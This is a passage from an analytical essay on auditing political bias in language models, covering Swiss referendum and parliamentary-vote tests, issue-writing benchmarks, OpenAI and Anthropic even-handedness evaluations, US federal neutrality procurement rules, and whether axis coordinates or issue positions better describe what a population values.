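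This defence works well for economics, where the models rank in nearly the same order on three separately written quizzes. It is weaker on the social axis, where the order depends on the quiz. It also assumes that the format affects all the models alike, which isn't always true. In Bućan and colleagues' study, the way particular models responded to particular personas accounted for 5% to 8% of the variance, more than the overall differences between models. Since two models can get the same total from opposite answers, researchers comparing them would do better to publish the answers to each proposition as well.

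Two of the audits also checked whether quiz results carry over to other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues asked their 26 models to rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than a reference based on media monitoring organisations. This is surprising, because one might expect a left-wing reader to find neutral news too right-wing. None of the quiz scores they tested significantly predicted a model's errors. With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

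Debevc and colleagues ran a similar check with hate speech. Personas that moved a model by several points on the chart had only a modest effect on its estimates of whether a text was hateful, and no single feature of the prompt dominated. The targeted group made a clearer difference. The models were best at recognising hate speech against LGBTQ+ people and worst at recognising it against women and black people, a difference that neither axis of the quiz would show.

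## Testing models on concrete votes: Swiss referendums and parliamentary records

A model's position on a political quiz did not predict how it rated news articles, but rating news is fairly different from taking a side in politics. A more direct test is to give models proposals that real voters and parliaments decided on and see which parties the models agree with.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models on concrete votes using Swiss material. Swiss citizens vote on national referendums several times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each proposal. Switzerland also has Smartvote, an election website where candidates and voters answer the same policy questions.

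### A questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler first gave models the Smartvote questionnaire from the 2023 election and kept the 66 models that answered enough of it. The analysis used 67 questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Each question had four possible answers, scored 0, 25, 75 and 100.

Two axes fitted to the answers of 184 members of parliament explained 66.8% of the variance in their answers. The first axis put the parties in almost exactly the usual left–right order. Barmettler then placed 66 models on these axes without letting them influence the fit. The models all landed close together, to the left of the average politician. As with the World Values Survey map, axes fitted to people may miss differences between models.

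In the second test, Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main version included only the booklet's short summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions in this version, which left eight models. Barmettler used the parties' official voting recommendations as a benchmark.

For each model, Barmettler calculated a rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and the model's agreement with them. A negative value means the model tends to agree less with parties further to the right.

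| | Questionnaire | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Social Democrats or the centrist Die Mitte? | Social Democrats, by 4 points | Die Mitte, by 22 points |

Most of the models agreed most with parties near the centre, and a rank correlation only detects a steady rise or fall, so the +0.34 does not mean that the models lean right on referendums. For example, a model would score 0.09 if it agreed most with Die Mitte, then with the Liberals, Green Liberals, Greens and Social Democrats, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

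A model's position on the questionnaire's main axis also did not predict whether it sided more with the Social Democrats or the People's Party on referendums (correlation −0.25, p = 0.55).

### How far the Swiss result goes

The correlation of −0.25 is weak evidence that the two tests are unrelated. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. The models also gave very similar answers to the questionnaire, which left little variation to base predictions on. On the main axis, the 66 models varied less than the politicians within four of the six parties did.

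The change in direction is better supported, because all eight models shifted the same way. But the models answer so alike that anything peculiar about these 48 referendums would have shifted all eight together. A general claim about questionnaires and ballots would rest on only one questionnaire and one set of referendums.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when they face a specific bill. This may be true, but a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is already quite specific, and the Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, which the main referendum version did not. The two tests also covered different proposals and gave the models different numbers of options, four in one and two in the other. Barmettler argues that this difference in options can lower agreement but can't reverse its direction. The benchmark also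 changed, from politicians' own answers to one recommendation per party, which hides disagreement within the party.

Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner used a better design to study Swiss politicians in *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (2010). They compared the politicians' Smartvote answers with their later votes in parliament and found that the two matched about 85% of the time. An earlier version, *The Strength of Promissory Representation* (2009), used 34 Smartvote questions that later came up in parliament. Doing the same for models would mean pairing each referendum with a questionnaire item on the same proposal. Without such pairs, we can't tell whether the models switched sides or just faced different subjects.

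The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain why models agree with one party more than another, but it could if Die Mitte was usually on the winning side, as centrist parties often are. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but the two models whose figures Barmettler gives had only eight such votes each.

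A Danish study also found a gap between models' questionnaire answers and the parties they recommend. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), models that answered a candidate questionnaire landed at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats. But when asked to recommend parties to fictitious voters, chatbots recommended three others disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. A lean to the left would not, by itself, explain this mix of parties.

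### Two models that voted No

Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 Swiss proposals, and Mistral Large on 8. To see whether ideology explained these low counts, Barmettler compared 23 proposals where a yes vote was progressive with 17 where it was conservative.

| | No, progressive proposals | No, conservative proposals | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
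| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Both models rejected proposals from either side at similar rates. Barmettler calls this change-aversion, because a No leaves the law as it is.

A left–right coordinate describes this pattern badly. Suppose each conservative vote counts as +1 and each progressive vote as −1. Grok's rejections of progressive proposals (+1) and conservative proposals (−1) largely cancel, so its average over the 40 proposals is +0.1. This makes Grok look like a centrist, although a centrist would accept many of the proposals.

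A model's coordinate also depends on which proposals are on the ballot. If 30 of the 40 proposals had been progressive, a model that rejected everything would score +0.5 and look firmly conservative. Willingness to approve change is a separate axis that an auditor has to measure on its own, for instance by reporting how often each model votes yes.

Change-aversion could make a model seem to move from the left to the centre, because left-wing parties recommended change more often than the others. But it can't fully explain the Swiss result, because the other six models voted yes about as often as no, and their agreement shifted too.

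It is also uncertain whether these two models have a real tendency to vote against change. Mistral mostly voted yes in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the questions in that language. Grok was more consistent across languages, but its yes rate rose from 6% to 25% when it was given the whole booklet.

A model might also favour the word "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, while varying the order of the answer options. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. Huang did not test Grok or Mistral.

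Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested whether models prefer inaction by reversing what happens by default. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to. Someone with a settled view about the deer would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Eight models answered no to both in 6% to 55% of 218 scenarios selected for being morally contested.

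A model biased toward the word "no" would also answer no to both questions, so this design cannot distinguish that bias from a bias against change either. For a referendum, an auditor could instead ask whether the current law should stay as it is. A model biased against change would then mostly answer yes, while one biased toward "no" would still answer no.

### Parliamentary motions on expert axes

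Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used far more votes, drawn from 2,701 motions in the Dutch parliament, 10,584 in the Norwegian and 2,480 in the Spanish. They asked models to vote for or against each motion, showing them only its proposal because the preamble often contains persuasive language.

They then converted the votes into positions on two Chapel Hill axes, economic left–right and GAL–TAN. The conversion is a regression fitted only to parties, whose votes and expert scores they already had. For each axis, it has the form

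$$\hat y=\bar y+\sum_j b_j\,(v_j-\bar v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the model's vote on motion $j$, $\bar v_j$ is the parties' average vote, $b_j$ is the weight of that motion, and $\bar y$ is the parties' average expert score. When Chen and colleagues left parties out of the fit and predicted their scores, the votes recovered 81% to 97% of the variance.

That is good evidence that the formula works for parties. Using it for models assumes that a model's vote indicates the same thing as a party's, which the check cannot show. The formula gives coordinates to any list of votes, even one that is all No. It also assumes that votes relate to the axes in the same way throughout the period, which for Spain is 2016 to 2025.

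The Dutch results show how the conversion can mislead. The models scored about 5 to 6 on GAL–TAN, close to moderate or mildly traditional parties. Yet the parties they voted with most often included GroenLinks–PvdA and the Party for the Animals, which score about 1 to 2. One explanation is that the models' votes followed no party's pattern closely, and inconsistent votes partly cancel out in the formula, which leaves a model near the average. In Spain, the models lay along a nearly straight diagonal line, as they would if they differed mainly in one respect, such as how readily they vote for any motion.

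Parties' votes, too, reflect more than ideology. Dewan and Spirling argue that in Westminster-style parliaments, opposition members vote against some government bills whatever the bills propose. If that also happens in the three parliaments studied here, the weights partly reflect who was in government.

In all three countries, models agreed most with left-wing parties. This is some evidence, though not decisive, against Barmettler's prediction that concrete trade-offs will shift models to the right in any country. A motion presented without context may not mention the trade-offs, and most of the models were small or old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5.

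*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that models become centrist when they judge concrete decisions. Five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent American presidents, twice a day for 30 days. The ratings followed party lines, with all five configurations rating the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and both Trump administrations negatively. This might reflect the merits of the actions or how they were chosen, since Vasilyev selected them with the help of one of the models.

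In one experiment that needed no axes, Chen and colleagues gave each model the same motion with different parties named as its sponsor. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini was less likely to support a motion when the named sponsor was a right-wing party. Since the text was otherwise identical, the party's name must have caused the difference.

### Writing about one issue at a time

Most people who use a chatbot for politics don't ask it to vote. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations and combined them into prompts. Another model then classified each response on a five-step scale, from only in favour to only against, or as a refusal. This gives a separate profile for each issue, so this part of the method requires no assumption about which opinions go together.

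In a November 2024 test of eight models, each model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that half or more of its texts on an issue fell in the same category. GPT-4o mini consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language but was neutral on the ethics of abortion. Its position on a single cultural axis would probably have predicted a progressive stance on both.

Röttger and colleagues compared models with parties on the 20 issues for which they found outside data, on a website where volunteers vote on political questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. This comparison assumes that the 20 issues, weighted equally, are a fair sample of what divides the parties.

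In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for the Swedish election of September 2026, testing six newer models on 107 propositions. OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts on 77 of them. Grok 4.3 wrote exclusively in favour of 50, more than any other model, although Grok 4.20 had rejected nearly every Swiss proposal. So a reluctance to approve change on a ballot doesn't necessarily carry over to writing.

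The Swedish prompts probably encouraged agreement. One neutral prompt was to write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is practically a request for arguments in favour. This may be why no model wrote mostly against any proposition under neutral wording.

The individual issues were more informative than the totals. Grok supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.2 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the other five models averaged about 0. It also opposed a third legal gender, which the others favoured. Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the distances between models and parties and found the Social Democrats closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant.

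Such an average can mislead even when the differences are larger. The researchers scored parties' positions as 1 or 2 points above or below zero. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would score zero every time, so the closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were.

### What concrete items give an auditor, and what they cost

Concrete items are useful mainly because their meaning does not depend on an axis. If support for tariffs moves from one side of politics to the other, a model's answer about tariffs still means the same thing, and the auditor only has to update the parties' positions. In *IssueBench*, for example, Republican voters score −0.24 on legalising same-sex marriage, which corresponds to 38% support. Gallup's 2022 figure of 55% would have put them slightly above zero. The models' scores of 0.91 to 0.95 are the same with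 either figure.

Testing models on concrete votes also shows patterns that a score on an axis would miss, such as Grok's No votes. Such tests are therefore useful for auditing, whether or not issue positions are also a good goal for an AI system.

The first limitation is that Barmettler's results describe models relative to Swiss parties, so a German or Brazilian auditor would need to use other proposals and compare the models with other parties.

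Agendas also become outdated. Once voters approve a proposal, rejecting it no longer means keeping the law as it is, and models trained later may know the result. Auditors therefore have to keep adding new items while retaining some old ones as anchors.

Finally, the Swedish study produced 107 scores for each model, and any overall figure requires a decision about how much each issue counts. Weighting the scores equally leaves that decision to whoever wrote the list, since a list with twice as many questions on migration gives migration twice the weight. Weighting by what voters currently care about seems better for an election audit, but the total could then change from one election to the next even if every answer stayed the same.

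## Neutrality rules for AI written in terms of political sides

Anyone who writes a rule requiring AI models to be politically neutral also has to choose the issues and decide how much each one counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and the United States government have all written such rules. The two companies compare how a model treats opposing views, usually those of American liberals and conservatives, rather than placing it on a scale as compass audits do. Their tests therefore depend on what those two sides currently disagree about. The government's rule bans partisan and ideological judgments but doesn't explain how to recognise them.

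### Equal treatment in place of a midpoint

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five ways in which a response can be biased. A model may present a political opinion as its own, cover one side more fully than another, amplify the slant of the user's question, dismiss the user's viewpoint, or refuse to answer without a good reason. (OpenAI calls these five "axes", but they classify a model's behaviour, not political opinions.)

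The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the main American party platforms and from cultural subjects such as parenting. Each topic has one neutral question, plus a mildly slanted question and an emotionally charged one from each side. On the Mexican border, for example, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, also one of the models tested, graded each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

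Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed more bias when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses showed any political bias, partly because users rarely ask slanted political questions.

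Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests that set the same task from two opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for a policy and another against it. According to Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test covers 150 topics common in American politics, each with one pair of opposing positions. Combining the topics with nine kinds of task gives 1,350 pairs of requests.

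A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. If $p_i$ is the probability that the grader assigns to "similarly helpful" for pair $i$, the score is the percentage of the $N$ pairs for which $p_i$ reaches one half:

$$E=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i\ge 0.5]$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the first four about equal. It measured refusal rates separately, and they ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

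GPT-5, which Anthropic used as the grader on a subsample, agreed with Claude 92% of the time about which pairs were even-handed. Human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. The 92% is somewhat inflated, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who usually say so will often agree by chance. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends more than the others on what the grader counts as equal treatment.

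Neither company has to say where the political centre is, which is an advantage because the centre depends on the axis. In the constructed electorate, the rotation would move a model at 0 on economics and −3 on culture from the exact centre of the main axis to 2.1 points left of it, without any change in its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also questions midpoints, because a model in the perfect middle of a political compass might be neutral or might just be biased towards "neoliberal centrism".

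Declining to take sides doesn't avoid the problem either. The Stanford Graduate School of Business warns that a neutral stance could reinforce the status quo, which some users would see as a slant. Grok's votes against nearly every Swiss proposal also favored the status quo, whatever the reason for them.

Equal treatment does need a list of opposing positions, though, and both companies took theirs from current American politics.

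### The federal procurement rule

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a July 2025 White House executive order, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Neutrality means that models must be nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

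The order does not define "partisan" or "ideological", but it lists ideas it associates with DEI, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. These are all more popular on the left, and the order gives no right-wing example of dogma.

The government's budget office followed with guidance in December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It doesn't list topics or set a passing score. Agencies must obtain basic documentation and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A score like Anthropic's could therefore help a company win a federal contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting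 vendors evaluate themselves.

Agencies applied the guidance differently in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made it mandatory across the department in May. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon's October guidance keeps both principles and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output.

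The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, relaxed its AI clause. The March draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma and, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause*, let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says the final clause, issued in September, requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

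### Immigration under three kinds of change

Suppose first that support for tighter border controls rises by 20 points among both liberals and conservatives. Conservatives still want tighter controls than liberals do, so values have moved along a fixed axis. OpenAI's five border questions and Anthropic's pairs still make sense. A model that helped both sides equally before the change would get the same score afterwards. But a rule defining neutrality as agreeing with the median voter would require the model to change its answers.

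Equal treatment works well as opinion moves along an axis, until one view has almost disappeared. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If 97% of Americans came to support tighter controls, someone would have to decide whether the view of the remaining 3% still deserved an equally good essay. The tests can't settle this, because they only cover topics that somebody has already judged contested.

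Suppose conservatives come to favour an open border because employers want workers, and liberals come to favour controls because they worry about wages. One of OpenAI's existing questions, "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?", would then have a false premise, so it would mainly test whether the model corrects it. The question about "racist border militarization" would keep its "liberal" label even though fewer liberals would ask it, which would distort any comparison between liberal and conservative questions.

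Swapping the labels would hardly affect the companies' overall scores. Anthropic's formula counts how many pairs are uneven, regardless of which side benefits, so its score would not change at all.

The overall score also doesn't show which way a model leans. Suppose a model treats 135 of 150 topics evenly, favours the liberal position on ten and favours the conservative position on five. It scores 90% and leans liberal. If four of the ten are immigration topics and the parties swap sides on them, the model now favours the liberal position on six topics and the conservative position on nine. Its responses and its score haven't changed, but it now leans conservative. Most public accusations of bias are about direction, so checking them requires up-to-date labels.

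Under the federal order, an argument for an open border would be a partisan judgment both before and after the swap, because one party would support it each time. But the order also mentions some ideas by name, including unconscious bias. If conservatives took up that concept, for instance to complain about how universities treat them, the order would still associate it with DEI.

Finally, suppose the main dispute shifts to a new question, whether foreign workers should come on temporary permits with no route to citizenship, and both parties split evenly on it. On the right, employers like the idea and nationalists oppose it. On the left, some people see permits as a way to help poor foreigners, while trade unions expect them to undercut wages.

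The old tests would miss this if their questions were only about admitting more or fewer people. A model could write three careful paragraphs in favour of temporary permits and a few weak bullet points against them every time without changing its score. It could also satisfy one of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude to have, that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal, because favouring permits would not reveal it to be either.

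Adding the new topic to Anthropic's test would barely change a model's overall score. The test would grow from 1,350 pairs to 1,359, and a model that failed all nine new pairs would drop from 95% to 94.4%. Anthropic weights every pair equally, but says that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or another measure of importance. If the new topic counted for 20% of the total, the same model would score 76%.

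A single pair of positions may not be enough either. Someone can want more or fewer immigrants, and want them to come temporarily or permanently, which makes four positions. Comparing each with every other takes six pairs.

The word "partisan" would not help a federal official here, because neither party has an agreed view. The official would have to decide, without guidance from the order, whether favouring permits is "ideological". The decision would probably vary between agencies and administrations.

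One part of the order would still work after all three changes. It lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgments, for example by sharing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation). A vendor could disclose an instruction to favour temporary permits without anyone having to say which side that is. But disclosure only works for judgments the vendor knows about, and a model can pick up an unintended slant from its training data.

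### Rewriting the tests

One reply is that these tests are meant for the present and their makers can rewrite them when politics changes. Anthropic says its test doesn't account for future changes in political debates. The copy of its question set that was online in June 2026 was labelled "V1", and anyone may reuse and adapt it. The federal guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Writing a few hundred new prompts is also cheap compared with repeating a national survey.

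This is a good reply to the charge that the tests will become useless, but it is less convincing on how anyone will know when and how to rewrite them. The scores won't show when a rewrite is needed, because a model can keep scoring 95% while the main disagreement moves to an issue the tests don't cover.

Party platforms are also a poor place to look for issues that divide both parties, because party leaders have good reason to leave such issues out. Democratic leaders kept race off the congressional agenda in the 1930s and 1940s for much the same reason. A test maker who took new topics from the platforms could easily miss temporary permits for years. Surveys would be better, as long as they asked about permits and the analyst checked for disagreement within each party as well as between the two.

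Even with good data, someone has to decide which positions are the new sides and which of them deserve equal treatment. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) quotes a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". It is still useful to test whether a model treats a published list of positions equally, but choosing the list is a political decision. In the companies' own tests, the developer chooses the list and then grades itself. Under the GSA clause, the government, which belongs to one of the sides, chooses the list.

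Rewriting a test also means that later scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a model scores 95% on the first version and its successor scores 90% on the second, the successor may be less even-handed, or the second version may be harder. This also matters for contracts, because the GSA clause requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. A contractor can't tell whether bias has increased by comparing scores from two different tests.

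The developer can also use an archived model as an anchor. If the old model scores 86% on the new test, the successor's 90% is an improvement.

However, changing the test does not change the models. OpenAI built its evaluation to train models as well as test them, so a model may have learned to be careful about the sides as they were when it was trained. It would need further training to become equally careful about temporary permits.

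## Describing a population's values to an AI system: coordinates or issue positions

Neutrality rules cover how a model treats the two sides of an argument. Some developers may also want a model to act on what a population values, for example when it moderates a forum or drafts a city budget. Someone then has to write those values down, either as positions on axes (a coordinate target), such as "one point right of the average on economics", or as positions on concrete questions (an issue target), such as "62% favour a higher minimum wage".

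### A target that changes by itself

In the constructed electorate, the main disagreement starts out as economics and then turns 45 degrees towards culture. Suppose a developer tells a system to stay at +1 on the leading axis and 0 on the others, and the system works out the axes afresh after each survey. Before the rotation, the target means (1, 0) on economics and culture. Afterwards it means

$$(\cos 45^\circ,\ \sin 45^\circ)\approx(0.71,\ 0.71)$$

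The system has become more right-wing on culture and slightly less right-wing on economics, although nobody edited the target. After the replacement, +1 on the leading axis means exactly average on the first two issues and one point to the right on the third, which the developer may never have thought about.

The developer could instead fix the axes and write "+1 on economics, 0 on culture", which keeps its meaning through the rotation. A target that gives only the economic position may not, because the system has to fill in the cultural position. If it uses the cultural position that usually goes with the stated economic one, its best estimate is the economic position times the covariance, divided by the economic variance. For a voter at +1 on economics, that is 0/4 = 0 before the rotation and 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 after it.

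### What coordinates are good for

Coordinates are compact and easy to re-measure. A few questions with high loadings are enough to estimate a population's position, as in the World Values Survey map, which uses ten indicators. Coordinates can also predict answers to new questions. Once a few hundred people have answered a new question, an analyst can estimate its loadings and predict the answer of anyone whose position is already known.

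Sometimes a very short description of people contains much of the information useful for predicting their answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much better a language model predicts people's answers when given information about them. Sorting people into two groups kept 51% of the usable information about them in a survey of American opinion, and 60% in a set of ratings of toxic content. Eight groups did about as well as a separate description of each person. Groups worked less well for moral judgments and ratings of hate speech, so the result may depend on the subject.

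A more ambitious argument holds that AI could hardly learn human values at all unless they had few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, proposes that evolution squeezed human motivation into a small number of channels, and that this is what makes it possible to infer people's values from their behaviour. The post relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for how many recorded stretches of behaviour, $m$, an AI system needs:

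$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\left(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\right)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions, $\epsilon$ is the error we tolerate, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $\gamma$ sets how far ahead people plan. With 10% error, a 5% chance of failure and plans of about 100 steps, ten dimensions require about 120 million recordings and a thousand require about 21 billion.

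But the post treats the number of recordings the formula gives as necessary, when it is only sufficient. An AI system might learn complicated values from far fewer. The formula also takes the dimensions as given and only applies to learning how much weight people put on each, so it doesn't cover a population whose dimensions change.

The post cites studies in which a few internal directions account for most of a language model's alignment with human preferences. One commenter replies that a model probably also has only a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works because the model already knows what elephants are. Another objection in the comments is that people learn complicated values from complicated experience even if the reward signals in their brains are simple. The post's author accepts that each dimension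 may need a long description, though not an arbitrarily long one.

Even if the argument is right about individuals, a few axes may not be enough to describe how people disagree. Two people may both care most about keeping their families safe but disagree about gun control because one thinks a gun at home protects children and the other thinks it endangers them.

### Opinions that the axes leave out

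Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked Americans about twelve issues and surveyed 515 of them again about two months later. The average correlation between first and second answers was 0.56 for the same issue and only 0.13 for different issues. If the answers came from one left–right outlook plus a lot of noise, these correlations should be about equal, because someone's first answer on abortion would predict their second answer on taxes about as well as their second answer on abortion. Dividing 0.13 by 0.56 gives a rough estimate of the correlation between issues without the noise, which is still only 0.23.

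Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, used the same surveys to measure how much of opinion an axis captures. The factor equation in the first section counted opinions specific to one question as noise. They separate the two:

$$y_{ijt}=\beta_j\theta_i+\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Person $i$'s answer to question $j$ in survey $t$ depends on the person's position on the axis, $\theta_i$, and the question's loading, $\beta_j$. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is the part of the person's view on that one issue that the axis doesn't predict but that the person still holds in the second survey. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, is whatever changes from one survey to the next.

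| Share of variation in answers | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the axes | 14% | 24% |
| Stable views on single issues | 42% | about 31% |
| Instability | 45% | 45% |

One axis captures about a quarter of the variation in stable opinion, and two axes capture a little over two-fifths. Among state legislators, one axis accounted for 55% of the variation in answers, compared with 15% among citizens on the same issues. This is why a single axis can describe Congress well but describe the people who elect it poorly.

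The shares also vary by issue. Opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care followed the axis most closely. Views on immigration and marijuana were stable but could hardly be predicted from people's other opinions. A system that followed a left–right coordinate would have represented Americans much better on Medicare than on immigration. The surveys date from early 2014, though, and opinion on immigration may well have become more ideological since.

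A single axis can also represent some people better than others. For people who knew little about politics, views on guns and unions were the best predictors of their other opinions, but for people who knew a lot, those views were among the worst predictors.

Defenders of coordinates can point out that the 14% figure depends on the scale. Most of the questions offered seven options, and grouping the answers into left, right or status quo raises the axis's share to 20%. People are more consistent about which way policy should move than about how far. Views that look specific to one issue may also belong to further axes that thirteen questions are too few to reveal. Even with a second axis, though, about 31% of the variation was stable but unexplained, more than the two axes captured together.

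Coordinates can also lead a system to act against the majority. *The Delegate Paradox* (Ahler and Broockman, 2018) illustrates this with five constituents of the California congressman Adam Schiff. They said how they would have voted on five bills that Congress considered in 2009.

| Bill | Constituents taking the liberal side | Schiff | Hypothetical moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledbetter Act (equal pay) | 4 of 5 | liberal | liberal |
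| SCHIP (children's health insurance) | 4 of 5 | liberal | liberal |
| Economic stimulus | 3 of 5 | liberal | conservative |
| Clean energy | 3 of 5 | liberal | liberal |
| Obamacare | 4 of 5 | liberal | liberal |

On average, the constituents took the liberal side 72% of the time. Schiff took it every time and the moderate took it 80% of the time, so the moderate is much closer to their average position. But Schiff agrees with 72% of their answers, and the moderate with 68%. (The paper gives 64% for the moderate, but the answers in its table add up to 68%.) The moderate also can't work out from the coordinate which bill to oppose. Opposing Obamacare instead of the stimulus would leave the moderate at 80% but reduce agreement to 60%.

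Ahler and Broockman found in experiments that people usually prefer a politician who agrees with them on the issues to one whose overall position is closer to theirs. People may well have the same preference when it comes to AI systems. But Ahler and Broockman's measure of agreement counts every issue equally, so a politician could score well by agreeing with voters on issues they hardly care about.

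Aiming for the middle of the left–right scale does not guarantee moderate policies. On the typical issue in Broockman's survey, about 45% of people chose a policy more extreme than the usual position of either party. People in the middle of the scale were no less likely to do this than people at the ends. Many people were in the middle because they combined strongly liberal views with strongly conservative ones.

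*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Britain using repeated surveys of the same people. It finds that some opinion is ideological and some is unstable, but views specific to single issues are also common and affect how people vote.

These findings weaken the claim that coordinates can predict views on new questions. If every pair of issues had a correlation of 0.13, a person's answers on all twelve would explain only about 8% of the variation in answers to a thirteenth. The axes help to predict which people will support a new proposal, but not how many will. The population's average position on each axis is zero by definition, so the factor equation's prediction for the population is just the average answer, $m$, which an analyst can only learn by asking people the question.

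### Lists of issue positions

An issue target avoids these problems because it assumes nothing about which opinions go together. In the constructed electorate, the rotation leaves the average answer to every question unchanged, so a target made of those averages remains correct. The target would not show that people who disagree about economics now also disagree about culture. That would matter to a system that mediates between groups, but would matter little to one that only needs to know what most people want.

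Issue positions go out of date, for example when voters approve a referendum proposal. A question's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. At 2% inflation, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs would be worth only about 3,300 of today's francs after ten years, so support for it could rise without voters becoming more left-wing. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal, as the General Social Survey's missing "should" showed.

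A list of issue positions is also noisier for one person than for a population. If 45% of the variation in answers is instability, one user would answer many of the questions differently two months later. Averaging over thousands of people cancels out most of this noise.

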